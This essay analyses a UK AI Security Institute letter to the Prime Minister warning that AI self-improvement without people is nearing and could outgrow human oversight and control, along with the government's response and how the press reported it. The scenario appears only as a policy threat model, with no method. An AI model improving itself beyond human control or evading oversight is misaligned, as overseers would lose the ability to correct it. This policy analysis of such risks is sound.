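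A minister could misuse AISI's name in the same way, by citing its tests as a reason to allow a release or its warnings as a reason to stop one, without saying what risk they have decided to accept.

### What AISI told the Prime Minister

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter dated 29 November 2026 about companies' use of AI to build their next models. If AI eventually did this without people, each model could design a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. The directors' main points, as the press quoted and summarised them, fall into three groups.

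| Kind | What the directors told Burnham | How others could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Companies are using AI to build their next models, and increasingly so | Compare the companies' research records over time |
| | Present safety techniques have "significant limitations" | Repeat the tests of safeguards |
| Judgements | Self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months" | Only partly, since nobody knows which steps remain |
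| | AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them | Not until it happens, or fails to |
| Hedges | "We believe, though remain highly uncertain"; "on the current course"; "could" | Ask the directors for a probability |

The Straits Times quoted a statement that there is "no reliable evidence" that safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. This statement is partly a finding and partly a judgement, because AISI looked for such evidence and found none, but also had to decide what would count as reliable. A company might cite years of improving safeguards as evidence. AISI could make a strong argument, though not one that amounts to a measurement, that success with today's models shows little about models that differ greatly from them.

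De Zoete and Burnikell also warned that clear signs of self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. This is the most important judgement for a minister, because it is a reason not to wait for proof. It is also hard to refute, because a lack of signs would be consistent with the danger being close or never arriving.

The Russian business outlet Inc. Russia reported that some of AISI's evidence came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from under 1% in February. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explained that "led" means doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The average OpenAI researcher was managing almost six working days' worth of work by AI agents every day, up from about half a day at the start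 of the year.

These figures are good evidence that AI does much more of the work than it used to. They are weaker evidence of how much faster research is going, because twelve times as much agent work need not produce twelve times as many discoveries. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also could not check all of the companies' internal measurements. Its *Technical primer*, published with the letter, acknowledges that progress could slow down as well as speed up. According to Inc. Russia, possible obstacles include shortages of computing power and new training data, and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

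"Highly uncertain" covers a wide range of expert opinion. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, called the idea of AI building ever better AI by itself "nonsense". He argued that a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself thoroughly in the real world. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told CityNews that companies were getting close to building such AI and that doing so was probably the worst idea in human history. To decide which of them to believe, Burnham would need to ask what each expects to happen next year.

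A year earlier AISI had kept closer to the science arbiter's role. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* introduced the *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a source of data that was "not intended to make policy recommendations". The November warning relied far more on judgement. That was reasonable, because a Prime Minister needs to know what his scientists expect as well as what they have measured, and the scientists clearly distinguished the two.

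### What Burnham told MPs

Burnham appeared on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons' other committees. He quoted the uncertainties in his evidence more fully than most politicians do. He read out the directors' central sentence with "highly uncertain" included, and Lynch and Corbett reported that he also read a passage saying it was uncertain whether AI could ever build more capable AI without people.

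He used stronger words himself, telling the committee "We're at the tipping point" and warning that AI could start to do serious damage. None of the passages that Lynch and Corbett quote from the letter mention a tipping point. 10 Downing Street used the phrase differently in its account of the same day, saying that the world is "approaching" a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. A listener could easily have thought AISI had found both that AI had reached the point where it might do more harm than good and that it was nearing the point where it might build itself.

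Burnham's main announcements were these:

1. **A Cabinet committee on AI**, which he will chair.
2. **Four principles.** People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.
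3. **A "Manchester Compact"**, an agreement on AI safety that he hopes the G20 countries will reach during Britain's presidency in 2027.

A prime minister could believe every word of the letter and still try to ban self-improving AI, pay for more safety research, or wait a year for better evidence. Burnham chose international rules, which means he judged that other governments would agree to them and that they would be worth the political effort, two matters on which AISI has no special knowledge.

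The timetable is also a political choice. G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If METR's latest rate holds, AI will by then be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as it can now. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the summit. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's meeting in Miami. Inc. Russia reported that AISI's draft standards for companies would be voluntary.

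When AISI writes standards, it moves further from pure testing. Its staff know better than most what a workable rule would look like. But a standard also sets how much risk is acceptable, and if the scientists write that limit into a technical document, ministers may approve it without noticing that they have made the decision.

Some journalists left out the directors' doubts. The Straits Times, which carried a Reuters report, quoted them in full. The Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24, in *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), omitted "highly uncertain" and presented the directors' conclusion as Burnham's. Polish Express said Burnham's advisers thought AI was close to escaping human control, a much stronger claim than that it could escape. ITPro's headline, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, added "soon", although the article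 was more careful.

### What changed Burnham's mind?

The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as writing that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July. He told the Liaison Committee that he "had to be persuaded" to give the AI minister a seat in Cabinet, and credited Kanishka Narayan with improving everyone's understanding since then. By September he was telling MPs that AI posed risks to national security.

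The cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions, came in the week before Burnham spoke. Officials took services offline as a precaution, but payments continued and there was no evidence that anyone had stolen personal data. Burnham said that the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, but investigators had not established who was responsible. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may have come from people looking harder for signs of AI.

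He then spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, the day before the date on AISI's letter. Unless he had seen a draft, the letter cannot have prompted those calls. The Budget had already put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street published its account of his announcements at 3.14 on Monday afternoon, ten minutes before it published the letter. The government had probably begun planning the Cabinet committee and the G20 agreement before the date on the letter, since governments rarely plan such things in one day.

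The letter therefore probably did not change Burnham's mind by itself. Tom Ough of UnHerd, also quoted by The Week, thought it took both the attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised" about AI. The attack made the danger concrete and politically urgent, while the letter gave him scientific authority for a policy he already seems to have been preparing.

The two also concern different dangers. Someone probably used AI tools to attack the DWP, a crime that better computer security could make harder. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote about AI that people might no longer be able to oversee. The attack is evidence that AI helps criminals, but it does not make recursive self-improvement more likely. A minister who confuses the two could spend money meant for one problem on the other.

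### Should the government publish its scientific advice?

Publishing advice lets people compare what advisers wrote with what ministers say they wrote. Anyone who read only that AI was close to escaping control could open AISI's letter and find the words "highly uncertain". Outside scientists can also challenge the reasoning, and MPs can ask a year later what the government did about the advice. SAGE published no minutes until late May 2020, more than two months after the first lockdown began, so few scientists outside it could point out mistakes when corrections would have mattered most.

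The public can take precautions only against dangers it has heard of, though ministers sometimes worry that frank advice will frighten people. Soon after publication, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack disrupted their first. He could hardly have done so while assuring them that all was well.

Keeping some advice private protects dangerous details and companies' secrets, but it also makes it easier for advisers to be blunt. A director who expects a letter to appear in the newspapers may soften it to avoid embarrassing the minister, or sharpen it to win public support, and either way the minister gets worse advice. Officials also need to be able to raise a half-formed worry and withdraw it a few days later.

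These reasons justify withholding details and early drafts, but not letting ministers choose which finished advice to publish, which is roughly what happens now. Burnham asked AISI to publish a letter that supported his plans. If its directors had written that his plans were useless, he could have kept the letter to himself, and as government employees they could not have released it. The Freedom of Information Act would not have helped much, because it lets departments withhold advice on policy that ministers are still developing unless the public interest in disclosing it is at least as strong as the public interest in withholding it.

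The Bank of England has a better arrangement. When inflation is more than one percentage point above or below its target, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why and what the Bank will do, and the chancellor replies in public. Neither can skip the exchange because it is inconvenient. AISI's directors could have a similar duty to write to the Prime Minister whenever a model passes an agreed test, with any dangerous details in a secret annex. The Prime Minister would then have to reply within, say, a month, stating what risk the government would accept and why.
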